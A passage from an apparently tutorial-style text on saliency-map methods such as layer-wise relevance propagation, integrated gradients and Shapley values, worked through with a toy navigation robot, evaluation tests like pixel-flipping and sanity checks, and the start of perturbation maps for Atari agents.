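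### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduces layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP uses the network's layers, whereas the formulas so far treat the network as a single function. It takes the output as the total relevance and passes this backwards from layer to layer until it reaches the inputs.

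Let $R_k$ be the relevance of a neuron $k$, and $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ the share that it passes down to neuron $j$ in the layer below. Each neuron passes down exactly what it has received:

$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}$$

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to $f(x)$, just as the current flowing into a circuit junction equals the current flowing out. Conservation fixes only the totals, so a propagation rule must determine how each total is divided.

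The alpha-beta rule treats inputs that excite a neuron separately from inputs that inhibit it:

$$R_j = \sum_k \Big(\alpha\, \frac{e_{jk}}{z_k} - \beta\, \frac{d_{jk}}{y_k}\Big) R_k$$

Here $e_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}^+$ is the excitation that neuron $k$ gets from neuron $j$, where $a_j$ is the activation of $j$ and $w_{jk}^+$ is the weight between them if it is positive and zero otherwise. The inhibition $d_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}^-$ is the same product for a negative weight. Summing these over all neurons $j$ gives the total excitation $z_k$ and the total inhibition $y_k$. The parameters must satisfy $\alpha - \beta = 1$ and $\beta \geq 0$. Suppose $h_1$, which computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, has a relevance of 0.5. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the sign receives 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the poster, which inhibits $h_1$, receives −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the two shares add up to 0.5. At a neuron with no inhibitory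 inputs, such as $h_3$, the second fraction is zero divided by zero. Small stabilising terms prevent the division error, but the neuron would then pass down twice its relevance unless the implementation corrects for this.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the rule loses its negative part:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{e_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k$$

Each neuron now divides its relevance among only the inputs that excited it, in proportion to how much each contributed. Montavon and colleagues report that this version was more stable on GoogleNet, a deep image classifier, while $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ worked well on the shallower CaffeNet. They suggest the second setting when heatmaps are too diffuse or to show evidence against a prediction.

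The robot's output of 3 is the sum of 0.5 from $h_1$, 0 from $h_2$ and 2.5 from $h_3$, so these are the neurons' relevances. Only the sign excites $h_1$, so it receives all 0.5. The sign and the poster excite $h_3$ in the ratio 3 to 2, so the sign receives 1.5 and the poster 1. The totals are 2 for the sign and 1 for the poster.

Ignoring the inhibitory weight causes the whole difference from gradient times input. The rule LRP-0 instead keeps positive and negative weights in a single fraction. The neuron $h_1$ would then give the sign 3 / 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the poster −2 / 1 × 0.5 = −1. With the shares from $h_3$ added, the scores are (3, 0), the same as for gradient times input. Samek and colleagues show in the 2020 review that LRP-0 always gives the same scores as gradient times input on ReLU networks without biases.

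Two other methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, also send a signal backwards through the layers. They produce patterns that people can recognise, but their scores need not add up to the output. They can also miss an input that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the network $\max(0, \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2))$ as a counterexample. With $x_1$ at 3, the output falls from 2 to 0 as $x_2$ rises from 0 to 2. Both methods still give $x_2$ a score of zero, because they block negative signals passing back through a ReLU.

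### Deriving the rule from Taylor expansions

The alpha-beta rule began as a heuristic. In 2015, Montavon and colleagues justified the case $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ with a method they called deep Taylor decomposition. They expand the relevance of each neuron separately, in terms of the activations one layer below, rather than expanding the whole network around one root point. The argument applies to ReLU neurons whose biases are zero or negative.

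Assume that the relevance of neuron $k$ is its activation times a positive constant, $R_k = a_k c_k$. Multiplying the constant into the neuron's formula gives

$$R_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} c_k + b_k c_k\Big)$$

which has the form of another ReLU neuron, with rescaled weights and bias. To find a root point, one shrinks all the excitatory inputs by the same proportion and leaves the inhibitory ones alone. When the excitatory inputs reach zero, only inhibitory inputs and a bias of at most zero remain, so the relevance must have reached zero on the way. This is why the biases may not be positive.

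Let $t$ be the proportion by which the excitatory inputs have shrunk at the root point. An excitatory input has moved a distance of $t a_j$, and the slope of $R_k$ with respect to it is $w_{jk} c_k$, measured just on the active side of the root. An inhibitory input has not moved, so its term is zero. The Taylor terms are therefore

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = t\, e_{jk}\, c_k$$

Between the root point and the actual activations the relevance is a straight-line function, so there is no remainder, and the terms must add up to $R_k$. Hence $t = R_k / (c_k z_k)$. Substituting this into the expression above gives

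$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{e_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k$$

and adding the shares from all neurons $k$ gives the simple rule.

In the robot's network, the relevance of $h_1$ is $0.5 \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. Reducing the sign from 3 to 2 while the poster stays at 2 brings this relevance to zero, so the root point is (2, 2). The sign has moved by 1 at a slope of 0.5, so its share is 0.5. For $h_3$, both cues shrink together to a root point at (0, 0), which gives the sign a share of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the poster a share of 2 × 0.5 = 1. LRP uses two root points for one explanation, one where the sign is as weak as the poster and one where both are absent.

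To repeat the argument one layer further down, the relevance of neuron $j$ must also be its activation times a positive constant. Rearranging the rule gives $R_j = a_j c_j$ with

$$c_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+}{z_k}\, R_k$$

This factor is positive but not constant, because $a_j$ contributes to $z_k$ and influences $R_k$. Montavon and colleagues treat it as approximately constant because $a_j$ is only one term in two nested sums. That seems plausible for a wide layer and less so for a narrow one. In the robot's network, the factor for the sign is 2/3, and strengthening the sign from 3 to 4 would raise the factor to 3/4. This doesn't affect the robot's scores, because no layer lies below, and the factors for the hidden neurons are exactly 0.5.

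A positive bias can make the simple rule assign too much of the output to an input. The neuron $\max(0, x_1 + 1)$ outputs 4 when $x_1$ is 3, and would output 1 if $x_1$ were absent. The rule still assigns all 4 to $x_1$, because it divides the output only among the inputs and $x_1$ is the only one. Montavon and colleagues recommend keeping biases at or below zero during training, preferring layers that add activations over layers that pick the largest one, and limiting the number of fully connected layers. If no suitable network exists, they suggest training one. For an operator who already owns a robot, this would mean explaining a different network from the one that controls it.

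In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) object to the method's derivation. A Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, meaning that no slope changes between them. The practical version of the method does not enforce this, and in a small test network they found a substantial number of root points outside the region. They also prove that if the root points stay constant when the input changes slightly, the method amounts to gradient times input. If the root points may depend on the input, they can be chosen to justify any explanation.

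This undermines the claim that the theory makes LRP trustworthy, although a rule without a proof can still produce useful maps. A more practical worry is that, in deep networks, the simple rule multiplies relevance by a non-negative matrix at every layer. Sixt and Landgraf cite earlier work showing that a long product of such matrices quickly approaches one that always yields the same pattern, only stronger or weaker. Heatmaps are usually rescaled before viewing, which removes the difference in strength. In that case, the maps for "left" and "right" would look the same.

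### The calculation in four steps

For the simple rule, a program can process each layer with four operations. In the tutorial's notation they are

$$z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk}^+, \qquad s_k = \frac{R_k}{z_k}, \qquad c_j = \sum_k w_{jk}^+ s_k, \qquad R_j = a_j c_j$$

The program runs the layer forwards with only its positive weights and no biases, divides the relevance by the output, passes the quotient backwards through the same weights, and multiplies the result by the activations.

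In the robot's output layer, the activations are (1, 0, 5), all weights are 0.5 and the relevance is 3. This gives $z = 3$, $s = 1$ and $c = 0.5$ for every hidden neuron, so the hidden relevances are (0.5, 0, 2.5). In the layer below, the activations are 3 for the sign and 2 for the poster. The positive weights, all equal to 1, connect the sign to $h_1$ and $h_3$, and the poster to $h_2$ and $h_3$. So $z = (3, 2, 5)$ and $s = (1/6, 0, 1/2)$. The factors are 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3 for the sign and 1/2 for the poster. Multiplying them by the activations gives relevances of 2 for the sign and 1 for the poster.

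LRP is fast because it needs only one forward and one backward pass. In the 2020 review, Samek and colleagues obtained about 204 LRP explanations per second on VGG-16, another image classifier, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion.

The first layer may need a different rule, because pixels and other raw inputs can be negative or have a fixed range, and the root point has to be a possible input. For pixels between a lowest value $l_i$ and a highest value $h_i$, with $l_i \leq 0 \leq h_i$, the deep Taylor rule is

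$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{m_{ij}}{M_j}\, R_j, \qquad m_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\, w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\, w_{ij}^-$$

where $M_j$ is the sum of $m_{ij}$ over all pixels $i$. For inputs that can take any real value, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i} w_{ij}^2}\, R_j$$

If we assumed that the robot's two cues could take any value, $h_1$ and $h_3$ would both divide their relevance equally, and the scores would be (1.5, 1.5) instead of (2, 1). The network and the input are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the assumption about which other inputs are possible.

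Scores that add up to the output are easy to summarise by region. For example, one can add up the relevance of all pixels on the sign and compare it with the total for the poster. Samek and colleagues (2016) describe a comparison of the relevance inside and outside the box around each object. Most of the relevance lay inside the box for aeroplanes and sheep, while the surroundings mattered much more for chairs and sofas. LRP can also trace only the relevance that passes through a chosen neuron, which helps separate parts of an explanation that overlap in the full heatmap.

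### When the poster becomes the stronger cue

If the light changes on the next trip so that the sign scores 2 and the poster 3, the output is still 3, but the active hidden neurons are now $h_2$, with a value of 1, and $h_3$, with a value of 5. The calculations are the same as before, with the sign and the poster swapped.

| Method | Sign and poster at (3, 2) | Sign and poster at (2, 3) | Sum of scores |
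|---|---|---|---|
| Squared sensitivity | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Removal | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Gradient times input | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 |
| Shapley values | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 |
| LRP with α = 1, β = 0 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 |

The methods behave differently between the two trips. Suppose the sign fades and the poster brightens at the same rate until both are at 2.5, and then they continue past that point. Just before it, gradient times input and integrated gradients both give almost (2.5, 0). Just after it, they give almost (0, 2.5), although the image and the output have hardly changed. Squared sensitivity jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Shapley values and LRP change smoothly and give (1.25, 1.25) when the two are equal. Montavon and colleagues consider this continuity a sign of a good explanation.

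The removal scores do not jump either, but they are (0, 0) at the tie. Covering just the sign or just the poster leaves the logit unchanged because the other cue is just as strong. Anyone who read these scores as a list of the evidence would conclude that the logit of 2.5 rested on neither cue.

One can soften the jumps by averaging. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

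$$\nabla_{\text{smooth}} f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

With noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each cue, the sign is still the stronger cue in about 92 per cent of the noisy copies of (3, 2). The averaged slopes are therefore about (0.92, 0.08), and they move gradually to (0.5, 0.5) as the cues approach a tie. The user also has to choose the amount of noise.

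### Why correct calculations disagree

Squared sensitivity and removal give 1 where gradient times input gives 3, because they measure how the output changes, while gradient times input divides the output between the cues. The methods that give (3, 0) and (2, 1) all divide up the same 3, but they compare the input with different alternatives. Integrated gradients considers only situations in which both cues fade together, and the sign is stronger in all of them. Shapley values also consider the situation with the poster but not the sign, where the poster determines the output.

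No further calculation can show which comparison is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same problem for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. At the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the 1, while Shapley values give each input one half. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They had hoped to find the right method by listing properties that any attribution should have. They prove that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable inputs equally, but methods that average over several paths, such as Shapley values, also have all the listed properties.

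Even with the same formula, different baselines can give different scores. Suppose both cues usually score 2 at this junction, and we use (2, 2) as the baseline instead of (0, 0). Integrated gradients then gives (1, 0). These scores explain why the logit is 3 rather than its usual 2, while the scores from (0, 0) explain why it is 3 rather than zero. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with no signal of its own and an output near zero, such as a black image. But the formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero. If the poster were black, the map could not show it, however much the robot relied on it.

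Instead of setting absent inputs to zero, some versions of Shapley values define $v(S)$ as the average output over all images that share the features in $S$. During the robot's training the sign and the poster always appeared together, so seeing the sign is enough to predict that the poster is there. These versions would therefore credit both equally, even if the robot looked only at the poster. Equal credit may accurately reflect how the sign and the poster occur in the building, but it is wrong about which of them the network used.

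LRP scores also depend on how the network performs its calculation. On non-negative inputs, a network that computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ also returns the larger number. At (3, 2), its two hidden neurons have values of 1 and 2. The simple LRP rule passes the 1 to the sign and the 2 to the poster, so the scores become (1, 2). LRP and Shapley values therefore agree in the table because of how the tutorial's network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two networks with identical outputs should receive identical attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) classifies SHAP as having this property and LRP as lacking it.

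The tutorial aims at a functional understanding of a network, which concerns only how outputs relate to inputs. By that standard, the difference between (2, 1) and (1, 2) is hard to defend, though one could reply that an explanation ought to reflect how the network works. The difference also doesn't help anyone predict what the robot will do in other conditions, because the two networks will always do the same thing.

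The scores also depend on which output one explains. In the 2020 review, Samek and colleagues describe a photograph of a passenger car and a locomotive. When they explained the raw score for "passenger car", both vehicles received positive relevance. When they explained the probability of "passenger car" relative to all other classes, the locomotive's relevance became negative. For an agent, one can explain the left turn's Q-value of 8.1 or its lead of about 1.54 over the right turn. The parcel in the robot's tray makes both turns valuable and might dominate an explanation of the 8.1, but it doesn't explain why the robot went left.

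Which score is useful depends on what the operators plan to do. If they take down the poster, its removal score of 0 at (3, 2) correctly implies that the logit will stay at 3. If they take down the sign instead, the logit will fall only to 2, and the robot may still turn left because of the poster. The integrated gradients attribution of (3, 0) doesn't show that the poster can have this effect. The Shapley value of 1 for the poster does, but running the network on an image without the sign would test the effect directly.

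## How can one tell whether a saliency map is right?

Running the network on an image without the sign tests only one feature. A photograph has thousands of regions, and people use a saliency map to avoid testing them all. They usually can't compare the map with a correct answer, because they don't already know what the network relied on. Researchers therefore test for properties that a correct map should have, or construct cases in which they know what the network relies on.

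Looking at a saliency map is not enough to tell whether it is right. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that a heatmap shows what the classifier relies on, which need not match human intuition. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a map that neatly outlines the boat is wrong, because it should highlight the water.

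### Small changes in the input

Montavon and colleagues propose testing maps for continuity and selectivity. Continuity means that if two inputs are nearly equivalent, their explanations should be too, provided the network's output is itself continuous. They measure it by the largest change in the scores relative to the change in the input:

$$\max_{x \neq x'} \frac{\lVert R(x) - R(x') \rVert_1}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}$$

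The numerator adds up the absolute changes in all scores, and the denominator is the ordinary distance between the inputs. For the robot's two cues, the inputs (2.51, 2.5) and (2.5, 2.51) are about 0.014 apart. Gradient times input gives scores of (2.51, 0) for the first and (0, 2.51) for the second, so the ratio is about 355, and it grows without limit as the inputs approach each other. With the simple LRP rule, the scores change by only 0.02 in total, so the ratio is about 1.4, which is the highest it gets for any pair of inputs.

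Montavon and colleagues also moved a handwritten "2" from left to right across an image and added up the relevance in each quarter of the image. The network's output changed little, but these sums varied strongly. Only the LRP rules derived from deep Taylor decomposition gave reasonably continuous results.

Continuity does not show that a method is right, since a method that returned the same map for every image would have a ratio of zero. A jump can also be accurate. Squared sensitivity jumps when the two cues are equal because the slopes of the network change there.

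### Removing what the map highlights

A saliency map is selective if the features it scores highest have the strongest effect on the output. The usual test is pixel-flipping, which removes features one at a time, starting with the most relevant, until none are left. The network's output is recorded at the start and after each removal. If the output falls early, the area under the resulting curve is small, which suggests that the map ranked the important features first. The test also works on text, where removing a word means setting the numbers that represent it to zero.

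For the robot at (3, 2), removing the sign first gives outputs of 3, 2 and 0. Removing the poster first gives 3, 3 and 0, so a map that ranks the sign higher does better on pixel-flipping. Gradient times input, with scores of (3, 0), and LRP, with (2, 1), get the same result because both rank the sign higher and the test ignores the size of the scores.

Montavon and colleagues illustrate the test by blackening 4-by-4-pixel patches of a handwritten digit. Deep Taylor LRP was more selective than sensitivity analysis or gradient times input. Black patches work here because the background is also black, so a patch erases part of the digit. In a photograph of a corridor, a black patch looks like a new object. If the sign were covered with a dark blue patch, the robot's network might treat the patch as part of the poster. The poster cue could then rise from 2 to 4, and the logit would rise from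 3 to 4 even though the map had correctly ranked the sign first. Montavon and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the altered image as close as possible to the kind of data the network was trained on.

Samek and colleagues had chosen differently in their 2015 comparison. They replaced regions with random noise, on the grounds that a region is highly relevant if arbitrary changes to it lower the score. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ILSVRC2012, which contains photographs of objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which contain scenes. Each region measured 9 by 9 pixels. They replaced the 100 regions that a map ranked highest, which amounts to 15.7 per cent of the image, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve:

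$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A higher value is better. For the robot, removing the sign first gives (0 + 1 + 3) / 3, or about 1.33, and removing the poster first gives 1.

LRP had the highest values on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution. Sensitivity analysis did worse than a random order of regions on SUN397, although on MIT Places it was at first clearly better than random. Both datasets were tested with the same classifier, which had been trained only on MIT Places. Samek and colleagues suggest that the classifier's gradients are unreliable on SUN397 because training never properly shaped its function there.

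As with occlusion, the score may fall partly because the altered image is unusual. Comparing each method with a random order helps, because the random order adds just as much noise.

Samek and colleagues also compared the maps' file sizes, assuming that a good map highlights the relevant parts and nothing else. For ILSVRC2012, the average PNG file was 154 kilobytes for LRP, 164 for deconvolution and 177 for sensitivity analysis. File size measures how tidy a map is, so a blank map would have the smallest file.

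### The horse classifier

A classifier's reliance on the copyright tag in horse pictures is probably the best-known flaw that a saliency map has exposed. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a deep network first trained on a much larger collection. The other, a Fisher vector classifier, relied on the tag. This older type of model feeds a summary of local image statistics into a linear classifier, so Bach and colleagues had to extend LRP to it.

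The two models were almost equally good at recognising horses on the benchmark. Their average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks images of a class above the rest, was 81.60 per cent for the deep network and 80.45 per cent for the Fisher vector model. But in the heatmaps for the example image, the deep network's relevance lay on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher vector model's relevance lay on the copyright tag in the bottom-left corner. The average heatmap over many horse images had a hot spot in the same corner, so the pattern was not limited to one image.

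Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that similar tags appeared on about a fifth of the horse images and that nobody had noticed them when the benchmark was set up. When they edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, but the deep network's prediction stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the picture as a horse.

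These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap alone, because they show that adding the tag can produce the prediction and removing it can eliminate it. But the edits were made only to individual pictures, and although Bach and colleagues predicted that the model would do considerably worse without the tags, they did not measure by how much. The effect on the benchmark score might be moderate, since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. For many of those, the model seems to have relied on the hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping.

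Lapuschkin and colleagues found these strategies by clustering the heatmaps of all horse images, a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis. It produced four groups: a horse with its rider, a tag on an upright picture, a tag on a wide picture, and hurdles with other context. It also revealed a flaw in the deep network. The researchers had made the aeroplane photographs square by repeating the pixels at the edges, which usually produced a strip of plain blue sky. The network used this strip to recognise aeroplanes, and changing the padding strongly affected its output. People had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the flaw, so a map may contain evidence of a flaw that its viewers don't notice.

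### Does the map depend on what the network has learned?

A saliency map can look convincing because it outlines the main object, but drawing that outline requires no knowledge of the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sharp transitions, and found that some looked strikingly similar. The paper therefore proposed tests that destroy what a network has learned and check whether the map changes.

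The parameter test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces the weights of a trained network with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compares the map at each stage with the original. The data test trains a second network of the same design on randomly shuffled labels. In the paper, this network memorised the shuffled labels of more than 95 per cent of its training images, but such a network can only guess on new images. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps cannot explain how images relate to their correct labels.

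The gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, which still preserves positions in the image. Guided backpropagation failed the parameter test because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. Its maps did change when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still highlighted most of the digit.

Whether integrated gradients and gradient times input pass the weight-randomisation test depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. A bird was still recognisable in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication by the input, which puts the bird's outline into the map whatever the gradient is. But the signs were scrambled almost immediately, and when the comparison kept them, the correlation with the original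 map fell to about zero. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports that the correlation for integrated gradients dropped to near zero once the last layer was randomised.

Two groups of researchers have disputed what a failure means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail because of the choice of images. A correct map for a network trained on handwritten digits highlights the digit, and a correct map for a random network may well do the same, because the picture contains nothing else. The similarity of the two maps is then not evidence about the quality of the method. Many photographs in ImageNet, the collection that Adebayo and colleagues used, also show a single object in the centre.

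To separate the two explanations, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. Its guided backpropagation maps for complete digits differed clearly from those of a random network. So these maps can depend on what a network has learned, at least on this task.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the parameter test itself. One problem is the way it measures similarity. A common measure is the structural similarity index, which includes the factor

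$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that returned pure noise would therefore get one of the best possible scores. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they did so well.

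The other problem is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower layers intact. Suppose the robot's lower layers extract only the clarity of the sign and the poster from the junction image. The floor then cannot affect the output, whatever random calculation the top layers perform, so a correct map gives the floor no relevance before or after the change. Binder and colleagues observed this in VGG-16 when they randomised everything above the twelfth layer. In the LRP maps, the surface of a lake and some grass stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish stayed relevant. In ResNet-34, some connections copy activations past a layer unchanged. Randomising one of these bypassed layers left the logits of the 1,000 classes significantly correlated with their earlier values, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

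Binder and colleagues also found that the parameter test and occlusion rank the methods differently. When they replaced regions with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Several members of the team had developed LRP and had an interest in defending it, but anyone can check the argument about noise from the formula.

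These objections make the parameter test a poor way to rank methods. They are a weaker defence of a map that stays the same when every layer is random, because no trained lower layers remain to explain it. Binder and colleagues accept that a good method should be sensitive to the network's parameters. The best defence of guided backpropagation is still Yona and Greenfeld's argument that the images left little room for the maps to differ.

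Researchers still use the test, sometimes to support conclusions that it can't support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image classifier called HiT. The maps changed when the weights were random, and the paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but a noisy map would have changed too.

### Cases with a known answer

A more direct check is to train a network so that we know what evidence it uses, then see whether the map highlights that evidence. For the robot, we could hang the blue poster at random junctions during training and reward a left turn only where it hangs. If the robot then navigates well, it must be using the poster, and a map that highlights the room sign is wrong.

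Yona and Greenfeld ran a similar test with images. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to handwritten digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy on new images, which is possible only if each relies on the right object. On the same images, the maps from both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

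Yona and Greenfeld repeated this with pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. A network fine-tuned on such pairs gave maps that highlighted only the espresso, while a random network and one without the fine-tuning gave maps that highlighted both photographs. The accuracy was about 77 per cent, so it is less certain that the network always ignored the baboon. They judged the maps by eye on selected examples and did not score them over a whole dataset. The objects were also large and separate, so a method that correctly highlights the espresso may still fail on a small tag in a corner, or on a flaw that has no location, such as the overall brightness of a picture.

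It also matters whether the person reading the map knows what to look for. The researchers in these experiments knew because they had planted the answer themselves. The people who missed the padding around the aeroplanes had not been told that anything was wrong.

### Maps that somebody has manipulated

The errors described so far were accidental, but saliency methods can also be attacked deliberately. Adebayo and colleagues cite two studies of such attacks, which change the explanations in unintended ways. Methods that lack continuity are easy to attack. When the robot's two cues are nearly tied, an invisible change to the image can move all the credit from the sign to the poster without changing the logit.

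Somebody with access to the network can do more. Suppose a robot relies only on the poster, and its logit for "left" is $1.5x_2$. In this building, the clarity of the sign and the poster always stands in the ratio 3 to 2. The robot's makers would rather have the operators believe that it reads signs, so they change the logit to

$$f(x) = 1.5x_2 + \text{clip}(x_1 - 1.5x_2)$$

where "clip" limits its argument to values between −0.1 and 0.1. A few ReLU neurons can compute this. The logit now differs from the original by at most 0.1 on any image whatsoever, and on images from the building it does not differ at all. But at (3, 2) the slopes have changed from 0 and 1.5 to 1 and 0. Gradient times input and integrated gradients, which used to give (0, 3), now both give (3, 0).

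The new map is badly wrong. It marks the sign as important, but removing the sign lowers the logit only from 3 to 2.9, while removing the poster lowers it to 0.1. Pixel-flipping reveals the manipulation, since removing the sign first gives an area over the curve of about 1.03, compared with 1.97 for removing the poster first. The makers could not easily prevent this without changing how the robot behaves when the poster is missing. Comparing the outputs on ordinary images would not reveal the manipulation, so an auditor who doesn't trust the supplier should test the effect of removing features and not rely on the gradient.

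### What the scores cannot settle

Even an accurate attribution may not show what an operator wants to know, such as how the output would change if an input were stronger. Suppose a network has a single input, with an output of 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and an output of 1 at the actual input $x = 2$. Any complete method, meaning one whose scores add up to the change in the output, must give this input a score of 1. Between those points, the output might rise steadily from 0 to 1, reach 1 at $x = 1$ and stay flat, or climb to 2 at $x = 1$ and fall back to 1. The slopes at $x = 2$ are then 0.5, 0 and −1, so making the input slightly stronger would raise the output in the first network, leave it unchanged in the second and lower it in the third. The score of 1 is correct for all three, so an operator can't use it to distinguish them.

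With several inputs, completeness no longer fixes each score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) extends the result to that case by adding two assumptions. The method must be linear, meaning that its explanation of a sum of two networks is the sum of their explanations. The class of possible networks must also be rich enough to allow very different behaviour near the same input, which ordinary neural networks are. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. For such methods, the theorem shows that using the scores to infer how the output responds to changes near the input can be no better than random guessing.

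This result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that the scores are uninformative for a typical trained network. The theorem of Geirhos and colleagues about feature visualizations has the same limitation. The result also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete and does describe the response to very small changes.

### What a passed test supports

Suppose the operators compute a map for this morning's junction image and replace the highlighted regions with plausible wall. If the logit for "left" falls much faster than when they replace regions in random order, they can say that on this image it depends heavily on the highlighted regions, compared with an image that has wall in their place.

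The claim does not extend to the next trip, when the light may be different and the poster may be the stronger cue. It also does not explain why the robot turned left rather than right, since the regions, like the parcel in its tray, may support both turns. Good average results over thousands of images are a reason to prefer one method to another, but any single map can still be wrong.

To conclude that the robot generally navigates by signs, the operators would need to collect saliency maps from many junctions and then run trips with the signs covered or moved.

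## How is a saliency map made for a policy, and what have such maps shown?

Before the operators collect saliency maps from many junctions, they have to choose which quantity the maps should explain. For a classifier, the obvious choice is the logit of the winning class. For the robot, the options include the score of the action it took, that action's lead over an alternative, and the value of the state, if the network estimates it. As the example of the parcel in the robot's tray showed, a feature can affect one of these quantities without affecting another.

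The input is also more complicated. A single frame of a game does not show which way a ball is moving, so many agents use earlier frames too. The network that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied receives the last four frames as four grids of 84 by 84 pixels. LRP gives every pixel in every frame a score, and they add the four grids of scores into one picture, which no longer shows which frame each score came from. Other agents read one frame at a time and carry a memory, a list of numbers that the network updates at each step. A map of the current frame leaves out whatever the memory holds. If a robot with such a memory read the room sign two seconds before the junction, the map at the junction might not highlight the sign, even though the turn depended on it.

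An action is also only one step in a long sequence, and many steps hardly matter. In *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and while the ball is far away it makes little difference where the paddle goes. Lapuschkin and colleagues measure how much the choice matters by the relative gap between the highest and lowest Q-values:

$$\Delta q = \frac{q_{\max} - q_{\min}}{q_{\max}}$$

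For the robot at the junction, this is (8.1 − 6.56) / 8.1, or about 0.19. For a fully trained *Breakout* agent, it was close to zero except when a falling ball had reached the height at which the paddle had to respond. At all other moments, all actions have nearly the same Q-value, so a map of the chosen action's Q-value mostly explains why the agent expects a high score, not why it chose that action.

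### Blurring one spot at a time

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for agents with a memory. The agents learned to play Atari 2600 video games using an algorithm that trains a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) in one network. Gradient maps of such agents were generally poor. Greydanus and colleagues suspected that the gradient points towards changes that would never occur in a game, so they chose a change with a physical meaning, which was to blur a small part of the frame.

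Let $I_t$ be the frame at time $t$, and $(i,j)$ the location to test. The altered frame is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

Here $A(I_t)$ is the whole frame after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask $M(i,j)$ is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, largest at the chosen location and fading towards zero around it. The result is blurred near $(i,j)$ and unchanged further away. In *Pong*, a simple table-tennis game, a blur over the ball gives the policy less certain information about where the ball is. A grey square would remove the ball, but its colour and edges would add new information.

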